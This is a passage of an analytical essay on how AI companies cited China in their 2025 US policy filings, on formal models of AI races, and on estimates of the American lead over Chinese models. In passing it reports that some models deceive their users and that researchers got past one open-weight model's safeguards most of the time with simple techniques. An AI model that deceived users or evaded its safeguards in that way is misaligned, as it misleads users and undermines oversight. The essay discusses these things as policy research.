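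Most of the export chapter would have no purpose without China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one, and remove the caps on how much computing power a country could buy. China and a few aligned countries would stay in the bottom tier, cut off from American AI systems as well as chips, and the United States would coordinate a global ban on Huawei's chips. OpenAI would give up any sales it might have made in China. The rest of the chapter is closer to a sales plan. Lehane proposed that the government think in terms of the "Total Addressable Market", a business term for everyone a company could conceivably sell to, which he defined as the whole world minus China and its few allies. OpenAI would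 want easier access to those customers even if China were not a rival.

For infrastructure, Lehane asked for government loans, tax credits and purchase guarantees, a law to get power lines built faster, and exemptions from environmental review that could include a national security waiver. Without fast action, he wrote, investors' money would go to "projects backed and shaped by the CCP". He gave no evidence that investors faced that choice. A better argument for the same request is that slow permits directly reduce the national lead if electricity limits how many models American developers can train. Any builder of data centres would want cheap capital and quick permits anyway. The infrastructure chapter also contains one of the few new duties Lehane proposed for AI companies, a requirement to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute".

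Lehane wanted federal agencies to approve and buy AI tools faster. The letter gives the China reason for this in a single sentence, about China's targets for using AI in its administration, security services and military. One possible criterion he suggested for quick approval was that a vendor have its own model in the top 20 of a recognised test, which would suit OpenAI and few other companies. OpenAI was asking the government to buy its product, and it would obviously do that even if China were not a competitor.

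Lehane gave figures for some delays, but not for delays from state laws. He wrote that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent, and that his changes would give agencies new tools about a year sooner. He also wrote that power lines can take ten years or more. He may have lacked such figures for state laws because most of the 781 were still bills, although the text of SB 1047, which he named, was finished.

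### Google and Anthropic on the same question

In its answer to the same request, Google (2025) asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, broad copyright exceptions, faster energy permits and easier government purchasing. Those are four of OpenAI's five requests, and Google did not cite China in support of any of them, which is the best evidence that OpenAI would have wanted them even without that reason. Google referred instead to a "global AI competition" and argued that the copyright exceptions would benefit science. It also opposed broad disclosure requirements and holding developers responsible when customers misuse their models.

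Google mentioned China twice in its filing, both times in a passage on patents. It wanted to protect inter partes review, which lets people ask the patent office to reconsider patents it should not have granted. Google said the number of American patents granted to Chinese holders had risen by more than 30 percent in a year, and warned that foreign entities could use bad patents to block American AI. The procedure works equally well against American patent holders, and Google did not estimate how many of the bad patents had Chinese holders.

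Anthropic (2025) mentioned China six times, three of them in connection with chips. It wanted controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia introduced for the Chinese market, and more money for enforcement. It also wanted high-risk countries to enter anti-smuggling agreements before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It asked the government to build its own ability to test models and to set security standards for the computers that train and run them. It did not ask for preemption or copyright relief, and it accepted that developers "like Anthropic" should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security.

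Among the more ordinary requests, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and for AI assistance wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video. It argued that without the new power, developers might move to authoritarian countries offering cheap energy, but the articles it cited were about the Middle East, not China.

The national-security framing also affected how Anthropic presented its worries about safety. Anthropic justified testing by the danger of biological weapons and cyberattacks. It came closest to raising the possibility of people losing control of AI when it requested a study of security requirements for "highly agentic models". Amodei later named loss of control as one of four risks that testing must cover. The company's priorities may have changed, but more likely it chose the concerns that this administration would listen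 to.

The companies' interests are clearest in their requests about the diffusion rule. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they were protecting American leadership, and each wanted a version of the rule that fitted its business. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule but open its top tier to more countries. Google, which sells cloud services, objected that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, wanted to tighten the rule. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic asked for a lower threshold to prevent smuggling.

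The table sets the main requests side by side.

| Company | Request | China reason | Who benefits | Cost the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption of state frontier rules | State laws bind American firms more than Chinese ones | Developers covered by those rules | Voluntary sharing of information |
| OpenAI | Fair use for training | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | Developers, at rights holders' expense | None |
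| OpenAI | Easier exports to friendly countries, strict limits on China | Keep chips from China and win markets before it does | Sellers of American AI | No sales to China and its allies |
| OpenAI | Money and permits for infrastructure | Investment would go to Chinese-backed projects | Data-centre builders, including OpenAI | Computing power for public universities |
| OpenAI | Faster government purchasing | China is adopting AI across its government | AI vendors and federal agencies | Continued security monitoring |
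| Google | Preemption, copyright exceptions, energy, purchasing | None; "global AI competition" | Developers and cloud providers | Cooperation with voluntary testing |
| Google | Lighter export rules | None | American cloud providers | None |
| Google | Review of mistaken patents | Foreign holders, including Chinese ones, could block American AI | Companies facing patent claims | Its own patents stay open to challenge |
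| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Slow China's development of powerful AI | Developers that don't sell chips | Little |
| Anthropic | Government testing and security standards | China is building AI with military uses | The government and established developers | Possible compulsory tests, security spending |
| Anthropic | Power and government purchasing | None; authoritarian states offer cheap energy | AI developers and federal agencies | None |

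### The government had asked about dominance

One reply is that the government got the answers it asked for. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) asked which policies would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) repeated the aim of dominance. Companies asked about dominance and burdens will bring up China and complain about rules.

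The wording of the government's request explains the companies' talk of American leadership. All three repeated its word "dominance", and its list of suggested topics included export controls and national security. The filings are also poor evidence of what executives believe, since lobbyists write them for the officials who will read them. But the government's request did not name China, which Google mentioned twice in its filing, Anthropic six times and OpenAI 36 times. Nor does its wording explain why OpenAI used China to justify its copyright request when Google made much the same request without that argument.

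### OpenAI's second filing

Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again on 27 October. By the same count, China appears eight times in this filing, always in connection with electricity, manufacturing or raw materials. Lehane's main concern was now an "electron gap". He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year, tax credits covering AI servers and data centres, federal grants and loans for manufacturers, a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials, and quicker environmental reviews.

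Lehane again asked for preemption for companies that cooperate with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. He still warned that a patchwork of state rules on national security could weaken America's "global leadership position", but he did not mention China in that warning. He conceded that states could usefully try out policies on child safety, AI literacy and worker training. The letter did not mention copyright, on which the whole race was said to depend in March, though it dealt mostly with energy and industry.

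So OpenAI had moved the China argument to whatever it needed most, as the shield reading would predict. By October the company was building data centres in several states and had plans for nearly seven gigawatts of capacity, at a cost of over $400 billion in three years. Yet the claim about electricity is much better supported than the one about state laws, because Lehane gave figures that others can check and AI development does need power. But those figures cover power for two entire economies. OpenAI's commitment for its data-centre programme was ten gigawatts in total, a tenth of what he wanted the country to add every year.

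### What researchers have found in the record

The fullest attempt to trace the argument across the industry is a paper by Yi-Ling Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Liu summarised it in May 2026 in Transformer, the magazine Hashim edits. The paper was forthcoming then and does not appear to have been published by early December. The summary gives many examples but does not explain how the four chose their documents or decided what to count.

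Liu reports that OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in its March filing and invokes it in every policy proposal. The count is right, but the second claim is true only if the covering letter is included, because the chapter on government purchasing doesn't mention China.

Some of Liu's other examples concern sales more than regulation. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and Palantir, a data company that works for the military, also pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same period, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The timing doesn't prove that the argument won them the contracts. A defence contractor also has a more natural reason to talk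 about a foreign military than a company disputing copyright law does.

Counting references to China can show which requests a company ties to China, where in a document it does so, and how that differs between companies or changes over time, but not whether the company means it or whether its argument about China is sound. Either someone who feared a Chinese lead in electricity or someone who only wanted tax credits could have written Lehane's October letter.

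Counting mentions of one country also misses other ways of making the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats Google's "global AI competition" and OpenAI's warnings about the CCP as signs that the industry had thoroughly adopted a national-security framing. That describes the language fairly, but the companies used it for different ends. Anthropic used the national lead to argue for a domestic rule. Its July 2025 response to the finished plan, *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, called strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development crucial to "securing American AI leadership".

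Companies' requests are harder to count in hearings than in filings, because witnesses answer the questions that senators choose. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests ("AI nationalism").

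The examples of AI nationalism include more than one argument. Rijul Gupta, the head of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. He objected to strict rules as China's approach, without addressing whether they would slow America down. William Dally of Nvidia wanted Congress to weigh national security and the abuse of technology against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Dally thus treated security and the lead as competing concerns, whereas Lehane presents them as the same cause. Other passages that Leach places under this theme, such as Altman's remark that new laws should not stop innovation by small companies, don't mention another country.

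Leach gives representative quotations but no frequencies, so readers cannot tell whether AI nationalism took up a twentieth of the testimony or half of it. The number of witnesses is also unclear, because Leach says in one place that 21 people testified and in another that industry supplied ten of 16 participants. Ten is a majority of 16 but slightly less than half of 21, and neither share quite supports the statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry. The evidence also does not show that senators got the idea from companies. Senator Chris Coons spoke at the first hearing about AI reinforcing the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and Gupta did not testify until the fifth.

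A company may also influence officials because it knows things they do not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which analyses the evidence cited in public comments on AI, complicates the comparison. Businesses cited less evidence of every kind than all other commenters except individuals who offered little information, and they mostly cited websites. Civil society groups cited each type of evidence at two to three times the rate of businesses. The analysis places the risk of capture with a small set of organisations that keep introducing their own research.

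In OpenAI's October filing, Lehane wrote that the first $1 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to GDP growth over three years, citing "an OpenAI internal analysis".

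## Whether a company's lead amounts to a national lead

When Lehane moved from the burden of state laws on companies to the danger for the country, he took most of the argument for granted. For any particular rule, it has six premises:

1. The rule slows the company. This is true if the rule uses up staff, computing power or waiting time that the company needs for its next model. It is false if the company already does what the rule requires, or can do it while a model is training.
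2. Slowing the company slows the country. This is true if the company leads the country and nobody at home is close behind it, or if the rule slows every leading developer at home. If a domestic competitor is three weeks behind, the country loses three weeks at most.
3. The rival country does not slow down too. This is true if its developers depend on their own research and chips. It is false if they copy American models, if their own government holds them back, or if both countries agree to slow down.
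4. The lost time matters for security. This is true if the new capability gives a military or intelligence advantage that the country can use before its rival catches up. It is false if armies and agencies need years to put a new model to use.
5. No other measure protects the lead more cheaply. This is false if the country could win back the lost time by enforcing chip controls or guarding model weights, at a lower cost than giving up the rule.
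6. The rule's own security benefit is smaller than the loss. This is true of a rule that prevents little harm. It is false of a rule that costs a month but stops terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon.

If one of these is false, China is not a reason to reject that rule, though there may be other reasons, such as its cost to small companies.

Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 paper that America's task was "largely to avoid squandering our advantage", since the democracies already had far more computing power. An opponent of domestic rules can agree and reply that the country should tighten chip controls and also reject the rules. That reply is good if each extra month of lead is worth as much as the last one. But if some lead is enough, a country that gains six months from chip controls can give up one of them for testing. Amodei takes the second view. He wanted both chip controls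 and transparency rules, according to the summary of his January 2026 essay in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

Whether the rival slows down depends partly on what it thinks winning is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose between racing and a moratorium. Racing makes a country faster and less safe. A country that wins safely gets 1, and a country that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is small, coming second is nearly as good as coming first, so neither country has much reason to accept the extra danger. The loser gets almost nothing if W is close to 1, so leaders who persuade both sides that the winner takes everything make the rival more likely to keep racing. Anthropic says, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why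 Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading labs "in multiple countries" to agree.

### Three American developers and a foreign one

Suppose American developers A, B and C will reach some important capability in months 0, 1 and 2, and the best foreign developer, F, will reach it in month 4. A's company lead is one month, because B is its nearest rival. The national lead is four months. This example covers only timing.

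If a lawsuit or a rule delays A alone by a month and a half, B gets there first. A loses its first place, which may be worth a fortune to its shareholders, but the country loses only one month, because it has B's model in month 1. A longer delay to A wouldn't increase the country's loss. This bears on Zuckerberg's old warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, because a measure against one firm sets the country back by no more than the gap between that firm and the next American one.

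If a law delays all three by half a month, A keeps its full lead over its American competitors and is still a month ahead of B, but the national lead falls to three and a half months. So a company can be badly hurt by a rule that barely shortens the national lead, and fairly comfortable with one that shortens it more.

Now suppose F copies A and always finishes four months after it. If the law delays the Americans by half a month, it delays F by half a month too, so the national lead stays at four months. A security rule can even widen the lead. If protecting model weights delays every American developer by half a month but lengthens F's copying time from four months to six, the national lead grows to six months.

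| Case | A | B | C | F | A's position against B | National lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 month ahead | 4 months |
| A alone delayed by 1.5 months | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 months behind | 3 months |
| All three delayed by 0.5 months | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 month ahead | 3.5 months |
| Same delay, F copies A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1 month ahead | 4 months |
| Same delay, copying takes 6 months | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1 month ahead | 6 months |

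A real follower does some of its own research and copies the rest. Suppose F copies A but could reach the capability on its own in month 5. Then an American delay of up to a month doesn't shorten the country's lead, because F is still waiting to copy A. Each further month of delay shortens it by a month. Both sides of the debate can therefore be right, one about short delays and the other about long ones.

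Treating a company's lead as the country's lead is nearly correct when that company is far ahead of every other domestic developer. If B needed until month 5, the national lead would be entirely A's, and delaying A by a month and a half would shorten it by the same amount. This assumption is also more accurate if B and C build on A's published research or train on its outputs, because whatever delays A then delays them too.

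### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, attacks the whole argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and defines it as the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He thinks it rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulation lasts, that rules are a heavy drag on development, and that getting there first makes a country safer on balance. (He calls the second one the "low drag" assumption, which is confusing, because the people he criticises believe the drag is high.)

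Few people hold the belief in that form. Amodei plainly doesn't, and even Lehane offered to keep the government informed about risks. Someone can reject the belief and still think that a particular rule reduces security more than it improves it, so refuting the belief does little to refute the strengthening reading. Abiri also doesn't ask whether slowing one company slows the country, only whether rules slow companies and whether speed helps the country.

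His best-known figure on whether the lead lasts comes from a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank there from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in about a year. He says this happened because the same performance becomes cheaper to reach every year, researchers publish their work and change employers, and Chinese engineers learned to economise when chips were short. But the votes don't measure how many months apart the models are, and two models can please users equally while differing greatly in their ability to do research.

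How quickly Chinese developers catch up could also support either side. If they do it by copying, the country loses little from a domestic rule, but if they do it through their own research, a two-month delay may use up most of a short lead. Abiri answers that a lead of months isn't worth a sacrifice in either case, but concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. So the disagreement is about how much a country can do with a short lead, which chatbot rankings don't measure.

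His evidence that rules need not slow anyone is weaker. He cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which selected firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent compared with the regulator's normal procedure. But this compares two approval processes, so it doesn't show that firms move as fast with approval as without it. Firms that completed the testing also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they had to be selected and then succeed, so they may have been better firms to begin with.

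The comparison with medicine has the same weakness. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator fees and deadlines. Drug makers gained, but a ten-month review would be more than twice the national lead in the example above. Abiri then offers what he calls early data from AI-specific regulation, but the first item is a survey about cryptocurrencies and other digital assets, not AI, in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would help the market grow.

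Some of Abiri's other examples concern AI more directly. IBM reported that using common standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, though this is the company's own account of a procedure it adopted voluntarily. Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. He mentions this to show that China regulates AI too, but it is also evidence that AI rules can cause long delays.

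He admits that bad rules can be a burden. The Dodd-Frank banking law raised the industry's costs by over $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. This conclusion is reasonable, and it counts against sweeping claims on both sides, including his own that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "illusory".

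Abiri is more persuasive on security, at least where he writes about copying. If a company races ahead without protecting its models, a hostile government can steal or download them and remove the safeguards instead of developing its own. He points to the leak of Meta's Llama model in 2023. This is a strong argument for rules on protecting model weights, and perhaps for limits on publishing them. It is a much weaker argument for the disclosure and liability rules he also defends.

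He also answers the argument that safety researchers need the most advanced models, saying that they already have access to models that deceive their users and still can't fix the problem. Rules can also leave room for research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists who had voluntarily paused work on recombinant DNA agreed to resume it, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. But the biologists had far less money at stake than AI companies do, and no government was telling them that a hostile state would get there first.

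### How rivalry lowers care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the idea that competition makes developers careless. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

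Suppose each team knows every team's capability, and the best team leads the second by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team on average, where e is the enmity between teams. The second team can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a margin of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.125, and the chance of disaster is seven in eight. Doubling the margin or halving the enmity would double the safety.

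More teams usually raise the chance of disaster, and so does more knowledge of capabilities. With two teams at full enmity, and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and two thirds if every team knows them all. With five teams, these figures rise to four fifths and five sixths.

Armstrong and colleagues don't distinguish between domestic and foreign teams, but their formula is easy to extend. Suppose A, B and C are American developers and F is a foreign one, with A 0.1 ahead of B and 0.4 ahead of F, and enmity at 0.8. A's safety is 0.125 because B is close enough to overtake it. A's lead over F would support a safety of 0.5, but B could overtake A at that level. If a domestic rule required A, B and C to keep their safety at 0.5, they would finish in the same order and F would still have no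 reason to try to overtake A. A stricter rule would give F a reason. This is close to Amodei's position that America can slow down by as much as it leads and no more. It also means that a wide national lead does little for safety unless a law or something else restrains the American developers together.

Only the follower's enmity matters in the formula, so American speeches about the horror of a Chinese victory do harm only if they make Chinese developers, or American ones in second place, more desperate not to lose. The model is also very simple. Teams choose once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and greater safety always means less speed.

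*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a laboratory game. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants generally responded to their opponent's last move. They were not running companies, but the same pressure on the second-placed player drives the formula.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a common rule could achieve. His model begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs take 18 months to get from one to the other, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same pace, set at whatever was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent. If the rule could delay them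 by no more than 12 months, the chance would be 47 percent. That last figure is the most useful for a country with a limited lead, because it shows how much a year of delay might reduce the risk.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less in Gan's model. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. A common delay is easier to accept because a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize depends only on how far ahead of the others it arrives. In the example, likewise, A keeps its place when a law delays everyone. A's competitors protect the country when A stumbles, but they also push A to hurry. Gan finds that two labs would race less hard than three, taking about 28 months with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe.

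Gan takes his inputs largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. His results support binding all American labs instead of relying on one lab's restraint, but because he leaves out foreign rivals, they cannot show that America could accept the delay without losing its lead.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the most capable AI model gets ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high. When they pace themselves, the leading firm may get some distance ahead of safety research, then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies but think it might also apply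 to the United States and China. If it does, Beijing might slow down for its own reasons, provided it thinks the danger is great enough.

In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals' progress increases the danger. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react later, so they need to see whether the other side is keeping its word. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is closer to how AI companies behave, since they release new models every few months and adjust to each other's.

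### Why a small lead might still matter

A lead of a few months would matter a great deal if AI took over the work of improving AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea as part of a "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, progress speeds up once AI does most AI research, and whoever reaches that point first improves faster than anyone behind. The leader then uses its models to design weapons and defences until it can disable its rivals with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in a rapid acceleration "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

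Gan's equations show how this could happen even if the follower never falls further behind in time. If capability is measured on a scale from 0 at the start of his 18 months to 1 at the end, a lab three months behind trails by about 4 percent of the scale after three months. When the leader finishes, the same lab is still three months behind but only halfway along the scale. A rule that delays the leader by two weeks would therefore reduce its capability lead only slightly early on, but may reduce it much more later. However, Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so speed and care would both be most valuable then.

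The second part of the defence is that a lead allows the leader to be cautious. Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could use up part of it making superintelligence safe and then offer China a deal from a position of strength. Amodei's reasoning is similar, and the formula Δ/e supports it, since the leader's safety rises with its lead.

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Aschenbrenner assumes China would wait while America pulled ahead, instead of attacking first. He also assumes Washington would care enough about safety to spend its lead on it, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They also cite doubts that the advantage would be decisive. Spies might soon pass the technology on, and the political scientist James Fearon thinks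 countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

These are serious doubts, but they don't make a small lead worthless. If there is a one in ten chance that a few months would decide the balance of power, a government has reason to protect those months. But that doesn't justify opposing every domestic rule. One American developer can't use the national lead to work on safety while another is a month behind it, so the plan to race now and be careful later requires some way to slow all the American developers when the time comes. A company that cites China to argue against creating any such power is opposing what would make the lead useful for safety.

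### Who controls the lead

The arithmetic so far depends on the country having whatever A has. But A's managers decide whom to sell to, which uses to forbid and when to release a model, and its shareholders receive the profits. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Investors would understand "anyone" to include other American companies. The national version uses the same reasoning about small leads that grow, but the lead in the pitch deck belongs to the companies' shareholders.

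A company's choices can keep its lead from being of much use to the state. Abiri notes that Google pledged in 2018 not to use AI for weapons and dropped the pledge in early 2025. While the pledge stood, a capability that only Google had would have counted towards America's lead on any ranking, but the American military could not have relied on Google to build weapons with it.

Publishing a model can also end the national lead without hurting the company. If A puts its weights online in month 0, F can run the model that same month, and the national lead in that capability disappears. A may still do well by selling computing services or by attracting developers who build on its model. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their findings slow down to the pace a common rule would set, since none of them can get ahead. But he notes that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Openness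 that slowed the race among American companies could therefore end America's lead over China.

The state could instead own the lead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. That would settle who gives the orders, but Rendall and colleagues worry that any American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Amadori and colleagues likewise doubt whether a state that won the race could remain stable internally. Leaving the technology with companies avoids giving the government total control, but it gives a few unelected executives a large say over a powerful technology.

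If A's lead is America's, elected officials have good reason to ask what A's models can do, how well A guards them, and whether A should slow down when they become dangerous. Most of the ways officials could get a binding answer involve domestic rules. Companies can reply that contracts and voluntary cooperation are enough. But under the voluntary terms Lehane proposed, OpenAI could stop sharing information at any time, including when its interests no longer matched the country's.

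## How large the American lead is and what rules cost it

Anyone who opposes a domestic rule because of China is comparing the American lead with the delay the rule would cause. Researchers and government testers published many estimates of the lead in 2026, ranging from about two to eight months. There is far less evidence about the length of the delay.

### The lead in months

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, whose developers keep the weights private. Raschka counted from the day a publicly available proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first matched Kimi's score on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. Kimi scored 337, and the leading model,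 Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States by about three months among models that anyone can download.

The figure of 93 days depends on the date chosen. The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and it has grown by a day every day since. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October, when the gap was 52 days. The national lead depends more on when a developer has a working model than on when others can download it. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The best open-weight model may also not be China's best model, since Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models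 proprietary.

Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October on Artificial Analysis's main index. On the other index, by Raschka's estimate, Anthropic had reached Moonshot's level seven weeks earlier. A rule that slowed only OpenAI that month could therefore have hurt OpenAI a good deal but reduced the national lead very little.

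Other general estimates are slightly longer. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its own index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the evaluator METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. At that lag, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla also found that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That extrapolation looks fragile because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, shows the average lag growing from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

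The longest estimate comes from CAISI, the American government's testing body. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, although DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and it finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

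The choice of tests largely explains why DeepSeek and CAISI disagree. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but that is much harder with a test it has never seen. CAISI also has a stake in the result. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the lead look large.

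Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did better in June with GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) rated it level overall with an OpenAI model from December 2025, a gap of six months. In cybersecurity it matched a Claude model from February, a gap of four months.

Cybersecurity is where a lead most obviously matters for defence, and the estimates there differ too. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October, found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and different models, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap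 widened.

A gap measured in months can also hide how differently two models perform. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. Yet Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and that one success may matter more than the average to the owner of a small, badly protected network.

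Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows what a company can do with a short lead. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". The researchers could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. The five months were useful because defenders had the model during that time.

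### Models, chips and customers

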